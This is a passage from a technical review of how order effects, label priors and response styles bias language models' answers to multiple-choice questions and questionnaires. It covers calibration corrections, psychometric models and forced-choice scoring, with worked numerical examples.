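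The design also limits what the study can show about order. The letters stayed in place when the options were reversed, so a preference for "A" would look the same as a preference for the top of the list. And for the four models that shifted the other way, one of the letter-scrambling checks mentioned earlier moved the answers by 9 to 13 points, about as much as reversal did.

### Varying everything at once

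Brucks and Toubia went further in separating label from position. They showed GPT-4 (its June 2023 version) three sets of items, such as three sets of countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. The sets were drawn at random, so GPT-4 should choose each of the two about half the time. They varied five features of the prompt in every combination: whether the labels were letters or symbols, the order of the labels, the order of the sets, whether the question said "closer" or "farther", and whether GPT-4 had to explain its answer. This gave 2⁵ = 32 prompts for each of 180 triplets of sets.

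GPT-4 chose the set that came first 63% of the time. When the labels were letters, it chose "B" over "C" in 74% of cases. The article also gives this figure as 63% in one place, but its breakdowns by condition fit 74%. Symbols such as # and % reduced the label bias but increased the position bias. GPT-4 chose the first set 54% of the time with letters and 73% with symbols. This agrees with the result for the labels "R", "S" and "N", and suggests that neutral labels are a poor substitute for shuffling, because a model without familiar letters relies more on order.

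GPT-4 was most biased with the most ordinary prompt. When the labels were in the order A, B, C and the question asked which set was closer, it chose B in 92% of cases. Asking for an explanation reduced both the order and label biases but did not eliminate them. Llama 3.1 showed a different pattern and was most biased with a prompt that used symbols. Telling the models that the order and labels were random had no effect on GPT-4 and made Llama 3.1 more likely to pick the second option.

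Taking the majority answer over all 32 prompts brought the choice between the two sets to 50% for both models. However, the 32 prompts treat the two sets identically, so a majority vote over random sets has to come out near 50% whatever the model does. Brucks and Toubia acknowledge that a coin flip would also be unbiased. Better evidence comes from their follow-up with single words, in which GPT-4's majority answer was more accurate than its answers to single prompts, as judged by a rough automatic measure of word similarity. For researchers who can't run a full design, they recommend at least balancing order and labels.

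### What rotation achieves on newer models

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tested cyclic permutation on four small models, taking a majority vote over the rotations. They used knowledge questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and ARC-Challenge, which covers school science. A better method should produce more correct answers on these questions. Their flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's choice differs in at least one rotation.

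| Model | Flip rate, MMLU | Flip rate, ARC | MMLU accuracy, one prompt | MMLU accuracy, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20% | 6% | 81.8% | 82.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 8% | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 14% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 30% | 59.1% | 61.9% |

Rotation changed many answers and improved accuracy by 0.3 to 2.8 points, at four times the cost. Some of the changes may be noise, since hosted models can answer the same prompt differently even on their most deterministic setting. But the models changed their answers less often on easier questions, which suggests that layout matters most when a model is uncertain about the content. Answers to opinion and personality items could change more often because these items have no correct answer, but Hanna and Feng didn't test them.

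They also measured how much a model's accuracy depends on the position of the correct answer. When Llama-3.1-8B reasoned before answering, this dependence fell from 5.6 to 0.8 points, but the flip rate stayed above 50%, so the model still changed its answer to most questions when the options moved. Checking how often a model picks each position can therefore miss unreliable answers to single questionnaire items.

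Repeating the same prompt cannot replace shuffling, because the order bias stays the same in every repetition. If a model chooses "favor" 90% of the time when it comes first, a thousand repetitions only estimate that 90% more precisely. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, cite an experiment in which GPT-4 reached 60.9% agreement when a fixed budget went entirely on repetition and 62.5% when part of it went on swapping the order, a small gain on the same budget. They add that estimating a label preference and subtracting it requires token probabilities, which companies rarely provide for hosted models. When a researcher gets only text back, they see shuffling as the one workable remedy.

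### The order of the questions

Earlier questions can also change the answers to later ones. In September 1997, Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy, varying which man came first. Each man's rating moved toward the other's when he came second. The share who said yes for Clinton was 50% when he came first and 57% when he came after Gore. For Gore, it was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came after Clinton.

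When people answer two yes-or-no questions, the probability that they say yes to one and no to the other is nearly the same in both orders. This regularity is called the QQ (quantum question) equality because it comes from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum measurement. In the Gallup poll the probability was 0.221 in one order and 0.225 in the other, and the equality holds approximately across 72 sets of survey and laboratory data. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) tested whether it also holds for a language model.

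Kang tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on 18 pairs of questions. For each pair, he recorded the model's probabilities for the answers to the first question. He then wrote each possible answer into the conversation in turn and recorded the resulting probabilities for the second question. He did this in both question orders and, for the 13 pairs with lettered options, with both assignments of the letters A and B.

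The equality failed on 13 of the 18 pairs, but these failures are weak evidence about order effects because on 17 pairs the model gave most of its answers with probabilities above 0.99. The probability of disagreement is then close to 0 or 1 in each order, and a single flipped answer can decide whether a pair passes. Swapping the letters changed whether the equality held on 4 of the 13 pairs. On one pair from 1997, the difference in disagreement between the two orders was −0.56 under one assignment and +0.92 under the other, so the average of 0.18 is far from both. Kang concludes that researchers should check for near-certain answers and balance the labels before they interpret such probabilities as a distribution of opinions. The result comes from one small model, and instructing it to answer as a survey respondent left 7 of 8 pairs just as extreme.

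Balancing question order also takes many readings. Kang's procedure needs 12 readings for each pair of questions with lettered options, and a 25-question survey contains 300 pairs. Covering them all could take 3,600 readings and would still not measure the effect of three or more earlier questions. Asking each question in a new conversation, as Meyer and colleagues did, avoids the problem. But the model then answers each question in isolation, while the human scores used for comparison come from people who worked through the whole questionnaire.

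## Estimating a model's preference for a label and subtracting it

Averaging over option orders takes five prompts for every five-option question, even if the model favors "A" by the same amount each time. Some researchers therefore measure this preference once and remove it from all later answers. They call it a label prior, meaning the probability that a model gives to a label before considering the content of the options. Most of these methods need the model's token probabilities.

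### Asking about nothing

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) introduced contextual calibration for OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. The prompts contained a few solved examples, such as film reviews labeled "Positive" or "Negative", followed by a new review for the model to label. The examples biased the model's answers. When they were three positive reviews followed by a negative one, a small version of GPT-3 labeled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. The same could happen in a questionnaire that puts many items in one prompt, because the model's earlier answers then act as examples.

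Calibrate Before Use (Zhao et al., 2021) measures the bias by replacing the review to be classified with "N/A". An unbiased model should then give each label equal probability, but with one pair of example reviews in the prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. To correct for this, the method divides each label's probability on a real review by its probability on "N/A", then rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, if a review gets 0.60 for "Positive" and 0.40 for "Negative", dividing gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05. These rescale to 0.48 and 0.52, so the answer changes to "Negative".

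The gains were large for models of that generation. When the largest GPT-3 sorted news articles by topic without any examples, the correction raised its accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9%. The gain also depended on the choice of empty input. On one sentiment task, all nine choices improved on the uncorrected accuracy of 66.5%, but the results ranged from 69.1% with "the" to 79.4% with "the man."

An input that looks empty may still affect which label the model prefers. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. If both the sentence and the question are "N/A", the model leans toward saying that the sentence answers the question, probably because the two strings match. The paper instead uses the model's average prediction over a batch of real questions as the prior.

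### How likely an answer is without the question

Longer answers have a different problem. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a question about the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 prefers "USA" to "Canada", but it prefers "Canada" to "U.S. of A.", because people rarely write "U.S. of A." and the more common names for the country take most of the probability.

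Their remedy is to compare an answer's probability after the question with its probability after a short neutral phrase:

score(answer) = P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral phrase)

In one example, the model must complete "The bar closed because" with either "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gave the first answer a higher probability. Dividing each answer's probability by its probability after the word "because" alone reversed the order, since "it was 3 AM" is an unlikely reason for most things but a good reason for a bar to close.

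Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, this score was the best method or tied for best on 62% to 87% of the datasets. It should suit questionnaires in which the model replies with a phrase, because phrases such as "Agree a little" and "Neither agree nor disagree" differ in length and in how often people write them.

On easy school science questions, though, the division reduced the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Many of the right answers were stock phrases, such as the usual explanation of how clouds form, so answers with a higher prior probability were more likely to be right. Dividing by the prior discarded that information.

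### Separating the label from the content

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, estimate the prior from real questions. Their method, PriDe, assumes that the probability of a label is proportional to a product:

P(label) ∝ prior(label) × preference(content shown under that label)

The prior covers the letter and its position together. Both factors are supposed to stay the same when the options change places.

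PriDe uses a small sample of questions, about 5%, with the answer options in every rotation. For each label, it averages the log probability over the rotations. Each option appears under each label once, so the options' content adds the same amount to every label's average. Converting the averages back to probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 leaves only the prior, the model's preference for each label.

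In the last section's example, a model chose "favor" with probability 0.9 when it was option A and 0.5 when it was option B. Label A had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 in the two orders, and label B had 0.1 and 0.5. Averaging the logarithms for each label and exponentiating gives 0.67 for A and 0.22 for B, which rescale to a prior of 0.75 and 0.25. Dividing the probabilities from either order by this prior and rescaling gives "favor" a probability of 0.75, the same result as averaging its log-odds across the two orders.

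The saving comes from reusing the prior. PriDe averages it over the sample and asks each remaining question only once. With four options this takes 1.15 prompts per question instead of 4. Suppose the prior for a four-option survey is 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1:

| Label | Observed probability | Prior | Observed ÷ prior | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
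| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

Option A still scores highest, but by a much smaller margin. B drops from joint second to last, because 0.2 is less than the model usually gives that label. D rises from last to joint second, because the model gives the label D only 0.1 on average, whatever answer it is attached to.

Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models on three sets of knowledge and reasoning questions. Llama-30B, an open model from 2023, showed a large bias, scoring 68.2% on MMLU when the right answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. For the same small amount of computation, PriDe reduced the bias more than rotation did. Most of the answers it changed were low-confidence ones, and the new answer was usually among the model's original top two.

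A prior estimated on one subject also worked on others, although accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different, such as humanities and school science. Zheng and colleagues recommend estimating the prior again when the questions change.

### What each correction changes

Researchers often measure label bias by how unevenly a model's answers fall on the letters. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show that this score combines two things. If a model picks the same option in every rotation, its choice lands on each letter exactly once, so only questions whose answer changes can make the letters uneven. The score, the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers, is therefore exactly a product:

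bias score = flip rate × positional skew

The flip rate, as in Hanna and Feng's study, is the share of questions whose answer changes, and the skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares among those questions. With four options, the skew is 0 when the changing answers fall evenly on the letters and 0.43 when they all fall on one. A model that changes its answer on 40% of questions without much preference for a letter (a skew of 0.10) gets the same score, 0.04, as one that changes its answer on only 10% but nearly always in favor of the same letter (a skew of 0.40).

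Ok and colleagues applied several corrections to 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. The table shows the results for questions with at least three options. The "reversal product" multiplies an option's probability when the options are listed in one order by its probability when the order is reversed, and picks the option with the largest product. The first two columns are average proportional changes, converted from the logarithms in the paper.

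| Method | Flip rate | Skew | Accuracy (points) | Share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| A version of batch calibration | −3% | −39% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | −42% | −37% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

After PriDe's correction, about as many answers still change with the order of the options, though the changes are less lopsided. If the prior were the same for every question and PriDe estimated it exactly, the corrected answers would be the same in every order. So either the prior varies from question to question or something else is causing the changes. Ok and colleagues don't distinguish between these possibilities.

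Using two orders reduces the flip rate much more, but the reversal product increased the consistency of wrong answers more than it increased accuracy. Nine in ten of the newly consistent wrong answers were already the model's most frequent choice for that question. In a survey, an answer that no longer depends on the order could likewise come from the model consistently misreading the question.

### Priors in recent models

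Most evidence for these methods comes from older models, but newer models can still have strong priors. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models, most of them open, on yes/no questions about what follows from sentences with words like "probably" and "must". They scored each model by its accuracy on questions where the right answer is "yes" or on those where it is "no", whichever was lower, so a model that always answers "yes" scores zero. Only 9 of the 29 did better than chance, and some models were biased toward "yes" and others toward "no".

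Hasan and colleagues also found accuracy gaps of up to 64 points between questions that had the same meaning but expressed negation differently. Misreading could explain part of these gaps, but they suggest that a prior measured with one wording may be wrong for another.

Compressing a model can also change its prior. People who run a model on their own computer often store its parameters, or weights, with less precision to save memory. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, simulated this on two small Qwen3 models. The smaller one put 40% of its answers on D at the usual 16 bits per weight, but 78% on A at 4 bits. A correction estimated on the original model would therefore have made the compressed one worse.

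Khan and colleagues mainly asked whether a fixed amount of computing is better used on more precise weights or on asking each question in more orders. They measured computing by the amount of weight data the computer reads. At 6 bits, the models lost no accuracy and each prompt required reading 39% as much data as at 16 bits. Two orders at 6 bits therefore required 78% as much data as one order at 16 bits, and were 4.1 points more accurate on the smaller model and 3.2 on the larger. Four orders at 4 bits required slightly more data than one order at 16 bits and were no more accurate. Khan and colleagues recommend 6-bit weights and up to four orders.

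This weakens the argument that averaging takes too much compute, at least for small models that researchers run themselves. The experiment used the simplest way of rounding weights, and larger models may behave differently.

### Removing the labels

If the labels cause the bias, a researcher could leave them out. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) put the same dash before every option and ask the model to write out its chosen answer in full. A small additional model then matches the reply to the option closest in meaning. This takes one prompt per question and doesn't need token probabilities.

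The first test compared lettered options with dashes on 1,000 questions made of random words. Each question had four random answers, one of which was arbitrarily counted as right, so guessing would score 25%. The prompt included five solved examples, and when the right answer was moved to a particular position, it was moved in the examples too. With lettered options, some models scored over 95% by copying the pattern. With dashes, several dropped to nearly 25%, though others stayed around 50%. Across real benchmarks, dashes cut the variance in accuracy between answer positions to about a third, with a small loss of accuracy.

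Zheng and colleagues had tried leaving out labels three years earlier. This reduced the bias in most models but usually lowered accuracy, and two sizes of Llama 2 became slightly more biased on some benchmarks. Options marked with dashes still appear in an order, as do those marked with the symbols that Brucks and Toubia tried, so the options in a label-free questionnaire need shuffling too.

Matching replies to answer options by meaning is also risky for rating scales. "Moderately Accurate" and "Moderately Inaccurate" are opposites, but they differ by two letters and appear in the same contexts, so a program that measures similarity may confuse them when the model paraphrases. Asking the model for the exact phrase avoids this.

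### Using these corrections on questionnaires

The studies above mostly judged corrections by accuracy. A survey has no right answers, so a bad correction wouldn't show up as a lower score. A survey researcher can still calculate the flip rate and the skew, but these measure consistency and balance. A model's answers can be consistent and balanced without reflecting the content.

On a rating scale, batch calibration can also remove the trait along with the bias. In a knowledge test, "A" might be Paris in one question and 1914 in the next, so a preference for "A" over many questions can't be knowledge. But "5" on a rating scale always means "Very Accurate", so a preference for it can be a real opinion. In the additive model, a respondent's average answer to forward-keyed items is θ + b, and subtracting its distance from the midpoint m gives every respondent a score of 3. With balanced keying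 the average is m + b, so the same subtraction removes only the bias. Batch calibration therefore works on a rating scale only if the items are balanced, and balanced items already make the correction unnecessary.

Yes/no questions have the same problem. If a survey asks whether each of twenty harmful acts is acceptable, a model that always answers "no" may simply disapprove of them all. Dividing by its average preference for "no" would then make it look undecided.

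Contextual calibration avoids this by using an empty statement, but it assumes that a model should give every option equal probability when the statement is empty. On a five-point scale, "Neither Accurate nor Inaccurate" is a sensible answer to "N/A". Suppose a model gives the five options probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.05 for the empty statement, and 0.05, 0.15, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.05 for a real item. Dividing the second set by the first and rescaling gives 0.15, 0.22, 0.11, 0.37 and 0.15. The midpoint goes from the most likely answer to the least likely because the model sensibly favored it for the empty statement.

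PriDe needs every option to appear under every label. This is possible for a list of religions or policies, but not for a rating scale, whose options can only sensibly be reversed.

Even for unordered options, a single prior may not fit every question. Suppose that on one question the model has no label bias and is exactly undecided, and that "favor" is option A. Correcting with the prior of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B lowers the probability of "favor" from 0.50 to 0.25, which creates an opinion that the model didn't have. Such errors partly cancel out in a knowledge test with the right answers spread over the letters, but in a survey that always prints "favor" first, they all push the result toward "oppose".

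Researchers don't need an answer key to check whether the prior transfers between questions. They can estimate it on some of the survey's questions, use it to correct single-prompt answers to a second group, and compare the corrected answers with that group's averages over all option orders. If the two disagree, the prior doesn't transfer.

The check reduces the number of prompts that PriDe saves. For 300 questions with five unordered options, full rotation takes 1,500 prompts and PriDe takes 360. Checking PriDe on another 30 questions brings that to 480. The remaining difference of about 1,000 short prompts is small for a study of one model, but it grows to more than a million if the model answers the survey as 1,250 personas. Such a study would also need to check whether the prior is the same for every persona.

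## Statistical models that separate traits from response styles

Balanced items, shuffled options and label priors aim to remove a bias before the researcher interprets the scores. Many psychometricians prefer to estimate the bias and the trait together, from the same answers. Few existing questionnaires are perfectly balanced, and balancing doesn't correct habits such as avoiding the ends of the scale. A statistical model can include a term for each habit and estimate how strong that habit is in each respondent.

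### Counting how respondents use the scale

A response style is a habitual way of using a rating scale, and researchers can measure it by counting answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* measures response styles this way in 37 models released between late 2024 and mid-2026. In 2020, 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 items on organisational change, engagement at work and job performance. Each model answered the same items while playing the role of 100 of these employees, each described by 11 facts such as age, education and length of service.

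The agreement index is calculated for the two questionnaires that have both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. It uses the half-sum formula for b but does not subtract the midpoint. The formula gives both kinds of item equal weight, so the index works even on an 18-item questionnaire with only five reverse-keyed items.

| Measure | Average difference from the employees | Range across the 37 models |
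|---|---|---|
| Agreement index (in standard deviations of the employees' scores) | +0.24 | −0.54 to +1.26 |
| Share of answers at either end of the scale | −0.22 | −0.27 to −0.12 |
| Share of answers at the midpoint | +0.17 | +0.05 to +0.29 |
| Spread of one respondent's answers (standard deviation in scale points) | −0.40 | −0.53 to −0.16 |

On average, the models agreed slightly more readily than the employees, but eight models, including all six Claude models, agreed less readily. The other differences were in the same direction for all 37 models, which avoided the ends of the scale and overused the middle even though the prompt told them to use the full range.

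Compressed answers can make a questionnaire look better than it is. Cronbach's alpha was higher for the models than for the employees in 79% of the combinations of model and subscale. But on a standard test, 67% of subscale pairs were too similar to count as separate measures for the models, compared with 33% for the employees.

Counts can't separate style from content, however. An employee who loves her job has good reason to answer 7 to every engagement item, but the endpoint share doesn't distinguish her from someone who picks extremes out of habit. The extra midpoint answers are also ambiguous, because a model given 11 facts about a person may choose a middling answer for lack of other information.

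### The graded response model and a factor for agreement

Item response theory replaces counts with the probability of each answer, given the respondent's trait and the item's properties. A common choice for rating scales is the graded response model, which the psychometrician Fumiko Samejima published in 1969. For an answer x on a five-point scale, it gives the probability of choosing option j or higher:

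P(x ≥ j) = 1 / (1 + exp(t_j − k·a·θ))

The trait θ is now on a scale where the average respondent is 0, and the keying k is +1 or −1 as before. The discrimination a measures how strongly the item depends on the trait. Each item has four thresholds, t₂ to t₅, with higher thresholds for answers that are harder to reach. The probability of choosing exactly option j is P(x ≥ j) − P(x ≥ j + 1).

Suppose a forward-keyed item has a = 1 and thresholds of −3, −1, 1 and 3. A respondent with θ = 1 answers 2 or higher with probability 0.98, 3 or higher with 0.88, 4 or higher with 0.50, and 5 with 0.12. Subtracting neighbouring values gives probabilities of 0.02, 0.10, 0.38, 0.38 and 0.12 for the five options, and an average answer of 3.48. Unlike the additive model, this model never predicts an answer above 5, and it allows some items to be easier to endorse than others.

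To capture acquiescence, the researcher adds a second quantity for each respondent, the bias b:

P(x ≥ j) = 1 / (1 + exp(t_j − k·a·θ − b))

Psychometricians call θ and b factors, and they call a factor's weight in an item its loading. The trait's loading is k·a, which changes sign with the keying, while the loading of b is 1 on every item. Setting b = 1 raises the respondent's average answer from 3.48 to 3.95 on the forward-keyed item and from 2.52 to 3.00 on a reverse-keyed item with the same thresholds.

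The effect of b shrinks near the end of the scale. For a respondent with θ = 3, the same bias raises the average forward-keyed answer by only 0.32 points, from 4.36 to 4.68. Unlike the half-difference formula, this model accounts for the limits of the scale.

### Why the two factors need items of both keyings

If every item is forward-keyed and equally discriminating, θ and b appear only in the sum a·θ + b, so, as in the additive model, no amount of data can separate them. If the items differ in discrimination, software can produce separate estimates, because b affects all the items equally and θ affects some more than others. But a real trait that affected every item equally would then count as bias.

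Reverse-keyed items make it possible to separate the trait θ from the response bias b. The variance of b raises the covariance of two items with the same keying and, after reverse-scoring, lowers that of two items with opposite keyings. In the additive model, if θ and b are uncorrelated across respondents and these covariances are 0.7 and 0.3, the variance of the trait is their average, 0.5, and the variance of the bias is half their difference, 0.2.

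The method's main advantage over simple averaging is that it doesn't need equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, though it needs enough reverse-keyed items to estimate the covariances well. The trait estimate θ still includes the effect of socially desirable responding.

### Models for extreme and middle answers

Tree models treat each answer as a series of decisions. On a five-point scale, the respondent first decides whether to take the midpoint. If not, it decides whether to agree or disagree, and then whether to choose the end of the scale or the milder option. Each decision has its own factor, so a language model that avoids the ends of the scale would score low on the last factor without any change to its trait score.

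In the simplest tree, only the choice between agreeing and disagreeing reflects the trait. This discards information, because someone who answers 5 to "Start conversations" is probably more extraverted than someone who answers 4. More complex trees let the trait affect the last decision as well.

The nominal response model doesn't assume the response options are ordered. Each option has its own weight on each factor, and the researcher can fix the weights to represent a particular response style. On a five-point scale, extreme responding is represented by giving options 1 and 5 a weight of 1 and the others 0. For midpoint responding, only option 3 gets a weight of 1. For the trait, the weights rise steadily from option 1 to option 5. Separating a strong trait from extreme responding works best with items on several unrelated traits, since a response style should appear in all of them.

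### Separating a model's lean from its judgments

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, use a different kind of model to ask whether language models differ in anything besides bias and noise. Ten open-weight models rated 107,083 words on 14 scales that psychologists have used with people, such as how concrete a word is or how masculine. Each model rated each word five times on each scale, which gave 74.9 million usable ratings. The researchers then divided every rating into parts:

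rating = μ + τ + β + ι + ε

Here μ is the average of all ratings on that scale. The word's effect, τ, is the consensus about it. The directional bias β is how far one model's ratings are above or below the others' across all words. The individuality ι is how far that model departs from the consensus on this word, after allowing for its bias, and ε is the variation between runs.

Suppose the average rating on the seven-point masculinity scale is 4.0. If "hammer" has τ = 1.2 and a language model has β = 0.3 and, for this word, ι = −0.4, the language model's five ratings of "hammer" should average about 5.1. This random-effects model is called crossed because every language model rates every word. Repeated ratings of the same word by the same language model are needed to distinguish ι from ε.

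Consensus accounted for 32.1% of the variance in the ratings and individuality for 16.9% on average, which leaves about half for bias and noise. Individuality's share ranged from 4.8%, for how positive a word is, to 34.0%, for masculinity. To check that the method wasn't creating individuality, Kriegmair and Wulff generated 100 artificial datasets for each scale with no individuality in them. The model always attributed less than 0.033% of the variance to individuality.

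They also tested whether a model's departures from consensus on 13 of the scales predict its departures on the remaining one. The model's own departures explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much variance as other models' departures did, so each model seems to have its own pattern of departures.

Some of the 16.9% may still be response style, because β can only shift all of a model's ratings up or down by the same amount. If a model's ratings are half as far from the average as the other models' ratings, a word that the others rate 2 points above average gets ι = −1, and a word they rate 2 points below gets ι = +1. The model's narrow use of the scale then counts as individuality, even though the model has no unusual opinion of any word.

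The artificial datasets don't rule this out, because they contain no departures from consensus. The comparison between models is more reassuring, because if models differed only in how widely they spread their ratings, one model's departures should predict another's about as well as its own. Multiplying τ by a separate factor for each model would measure the effect directly.

Like batch calibration, this equation works for a personality questionnaire only if the items are balanced. Otherwise, β includes the trait as well as the bias. The word ratings had no reversed versions, so their β may also include real opinions, such as a view that words in general are rather masculine.

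### Treating refusal as a separate answer

Language models sometimes decline to answer, and forced-choice questionnaires hide this. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, therefore model refusal and agreement separately. They wrote 105 statements on US economic and social politics and let the models respond freely. Another language model then sorted each reply into one of four degrees of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

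The first stage estimates the probability of a refusal with a two-outcome graded response formula. Here θ is the tendency to refuse, and each statement has one threshold and its own discrimination. The second stage fits a generalized partial credit model to only the replies that express a position. This model describes the odds of choosing each option over its neighbour, and uses a new θ that runs from left to right.

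Wachter and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and a very small Llama model, both now old, along with versions of each that they had trained toward conservative or liberal views. The original GPT-3.5 refused 93% of the time and the original Llama 55%, while the four trained versions refused between 0.4% and 13% of the time. The researchers conclude that off-the-shelf models mostly avoid politics and are less partisan than earlier tests suggested.

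The refusal rates support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. GPT-3.5's political score rests on the 7% of replies that took a position, about eight statements per run, and these may be the statements it treated as least contentious. The second stage also has no factor for acquiescence, so a tendency to agree could still affect the score.

Refusals could also explain some of the midpoint answers in the 37-model audit. The models had to return a number for every item, so a model that would otherwise have declined could have chosen 3. Wachter and colleagues cite research on people suggesting that a middle option is ambiguous and isn't equivalent to declining to answer.

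### A factor shared by 45 questionnaires

If response style affects every questionnaire, scores on unrelated questionnaires should be correlated. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, with one item per prompt. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and looked for patterns across the scores. One component explained 47.1% of the variance, and the next explained 12.0%. The first component was related to questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness, personality and emotional control.

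They interpret the component partly as a willingness to claim inner experience. When the prompt asked for the answers of a typical human, the variance between models fell by about 61%. The models' scores on the component correlated 0.86 with a score that gave more weight to the items on which the models' disagreement had fallen most. Human raters judged 289 items without seeing the models' answers. Correlations with the component tended to be higher for items about inner life and lower for items that make the respondent look good. Together, six rated properties explained 22% of the differences between items.

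A tendency to agree with items regardless of content could also explain part of the result from Plisiecki and colleagues, who took the weights for each questionnaire's score from the data without using its scoring key. Meyer and colleagues found that models differ more in bias than in trait on the Big Five. Where this is true, the raw answers to forward- and reverse-keyed items rise and fall together, and the strongest pattern in the data is the bias.

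The items give some support to this reading. Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative correlations come from one inventory of sensitivity to reward and threat. Its published scale runs from 1 for "very true for me" to 4 for "very false for me". If the researchers kept that direction, models high on the component agreed more with "How I dress is important to me", just as they did with "I consider the people I work with to be my friends". Neither statement has much to do with inner experience.

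The fit isn't perfect, since the same models tended to reject a statement about remaining calm when things go wrong. Still, a component that covers so many unrelated subjects looks more like a response style than like any of the traits the questionnaires were written to measure. It isn't strictly a style, because the content of the items matters. Plisiecki and colleagues didn't add a separate acquiescence factor, which would show how much of the 47.1% is simple agreement. One of the 45 questionnaires would be a useful check because its items ask about a made-up word, so agreement with them can't reflect a real opinion.

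### Who counts as the respondent

All these statistical models estimate how much respondents vary, so the results depend on what the researcher counts as a respondent. Plisiecki and colleagues treat each language model as one respondent, so the variance of b describes how much language models differ in bias. This is the natural choice for comparing language models, but it gives small samples. A graded response model for a 60-item questionnaire has 300 item parameters to estimate (four thresholds and a discrimination for each item), and 50 language models would supply only 3,000 answers.

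Wachter and colleagues ran each of their six models 105 times and counted each run as a respondent, for a total of 630. But repeated runs of one model differ only through random sampling, so the data contain six distinct respondents, each measured many times. A statement's discrimination therefore mostly reflects how well it separates the versions trained toward the left from those trained toward the right.

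In the 37-model audit, each respondent is a persona, and the variance measures how differently one model plays different people. These differences are fairly stable for most models. When 31 models each answered 20 times as the same employees, the median reliability was 0.87, compared with a published figure of 0.78 for people who answer twice.

Personas are easy to produce in large numbers, but they can hide a model's bias. If a model adds b = 0.5 to every persona's answers, the bias doesn't vary between respondents. An acquiescence factor fitted to that model's answers alone therefore can't detect it, and the estimated item thresholds absorb the shift. Only a comparison with other models or with people can reveal the bias, which is why the audit's human sample is so useful. Researchers disagree about whether variation between models or within one model is better evidence of a trait.

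### How much of the toolkit researchers have used

The four studies use only some of the methods psychologists have developed for people. The audit counts answers, Kriegmair and Wulff estimate one constant shift per model, and Plisiecki and colleagues look for shared patterns without specifying a style in advance. Wachter and colleagues fit item response models, but only to refusal and agreement. None of the four fits an acquiescence factor, a tree model or a nominal response model. Forced-choice answers need a different kind of model, one for comparisons between statements.

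The formulas that Meyer and colleagues applied to 56 models come closest to a model with an acquiescence factor, but they give every item the same discrimination and do not account for the limits of the scale. The audit's answers would support a fuller version, since they cover 37 models with about 100 personas each, and 33 of the items come from questionnaires keyed in both directions. A researcher could fit a bias for each model and for each persona within it, and so estimate a model's constant bias, like the b = 0.5 above, relative to the other models.

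## Forced-choice questionnaires

The statistical models in the last section keep the rating scale and estimate its biases afterwards. Advocates of forced choice think the scale itself causes the biases. Someone who rates "Make friends easily" from 1 to 7 has to decide what a 6 means, and can give a 6 to every flattering statement in the questionnaire. In a forced-choice questionnaire, the respondent sees a block of two or more statements and picks the one that fits best, or ranks them all. *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2011) gives an example block that includes "I manage to relax easily" and "I am careful over detail".

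A respondent can't agree with every statement in a block. In the additive model, a tendency to agree adds the same b to both statements, so b cancels out when the respondent compares them. If the statements are also equally flattering, a respondent who wants to look good has no obvious answer. There is some evidence that forced choice works with people. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, cite a study of managers judging their staff, a task in which one general impression often influences every rating. When the managers had to choose between statements, their judgments correlated up to 50% more strongly with related personal attributes.

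### Scores that always add up to the same total

The traditional way to score these questionnaires is to give points for rank. In a block of three, the top statement adds 2 points to its trait, the middle one adds 1 and the last adds none. Suppose a questionnaire has ten blocks, each with one forward-keyed statement for each of three traits, and two respondents rank the statements without any noise:

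| | Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Openness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A, true traits (1 to 5) | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.2 | |
| Respondent B, true traits (1 to 5) | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | |
| Respondent A, score | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Respondent B, score | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

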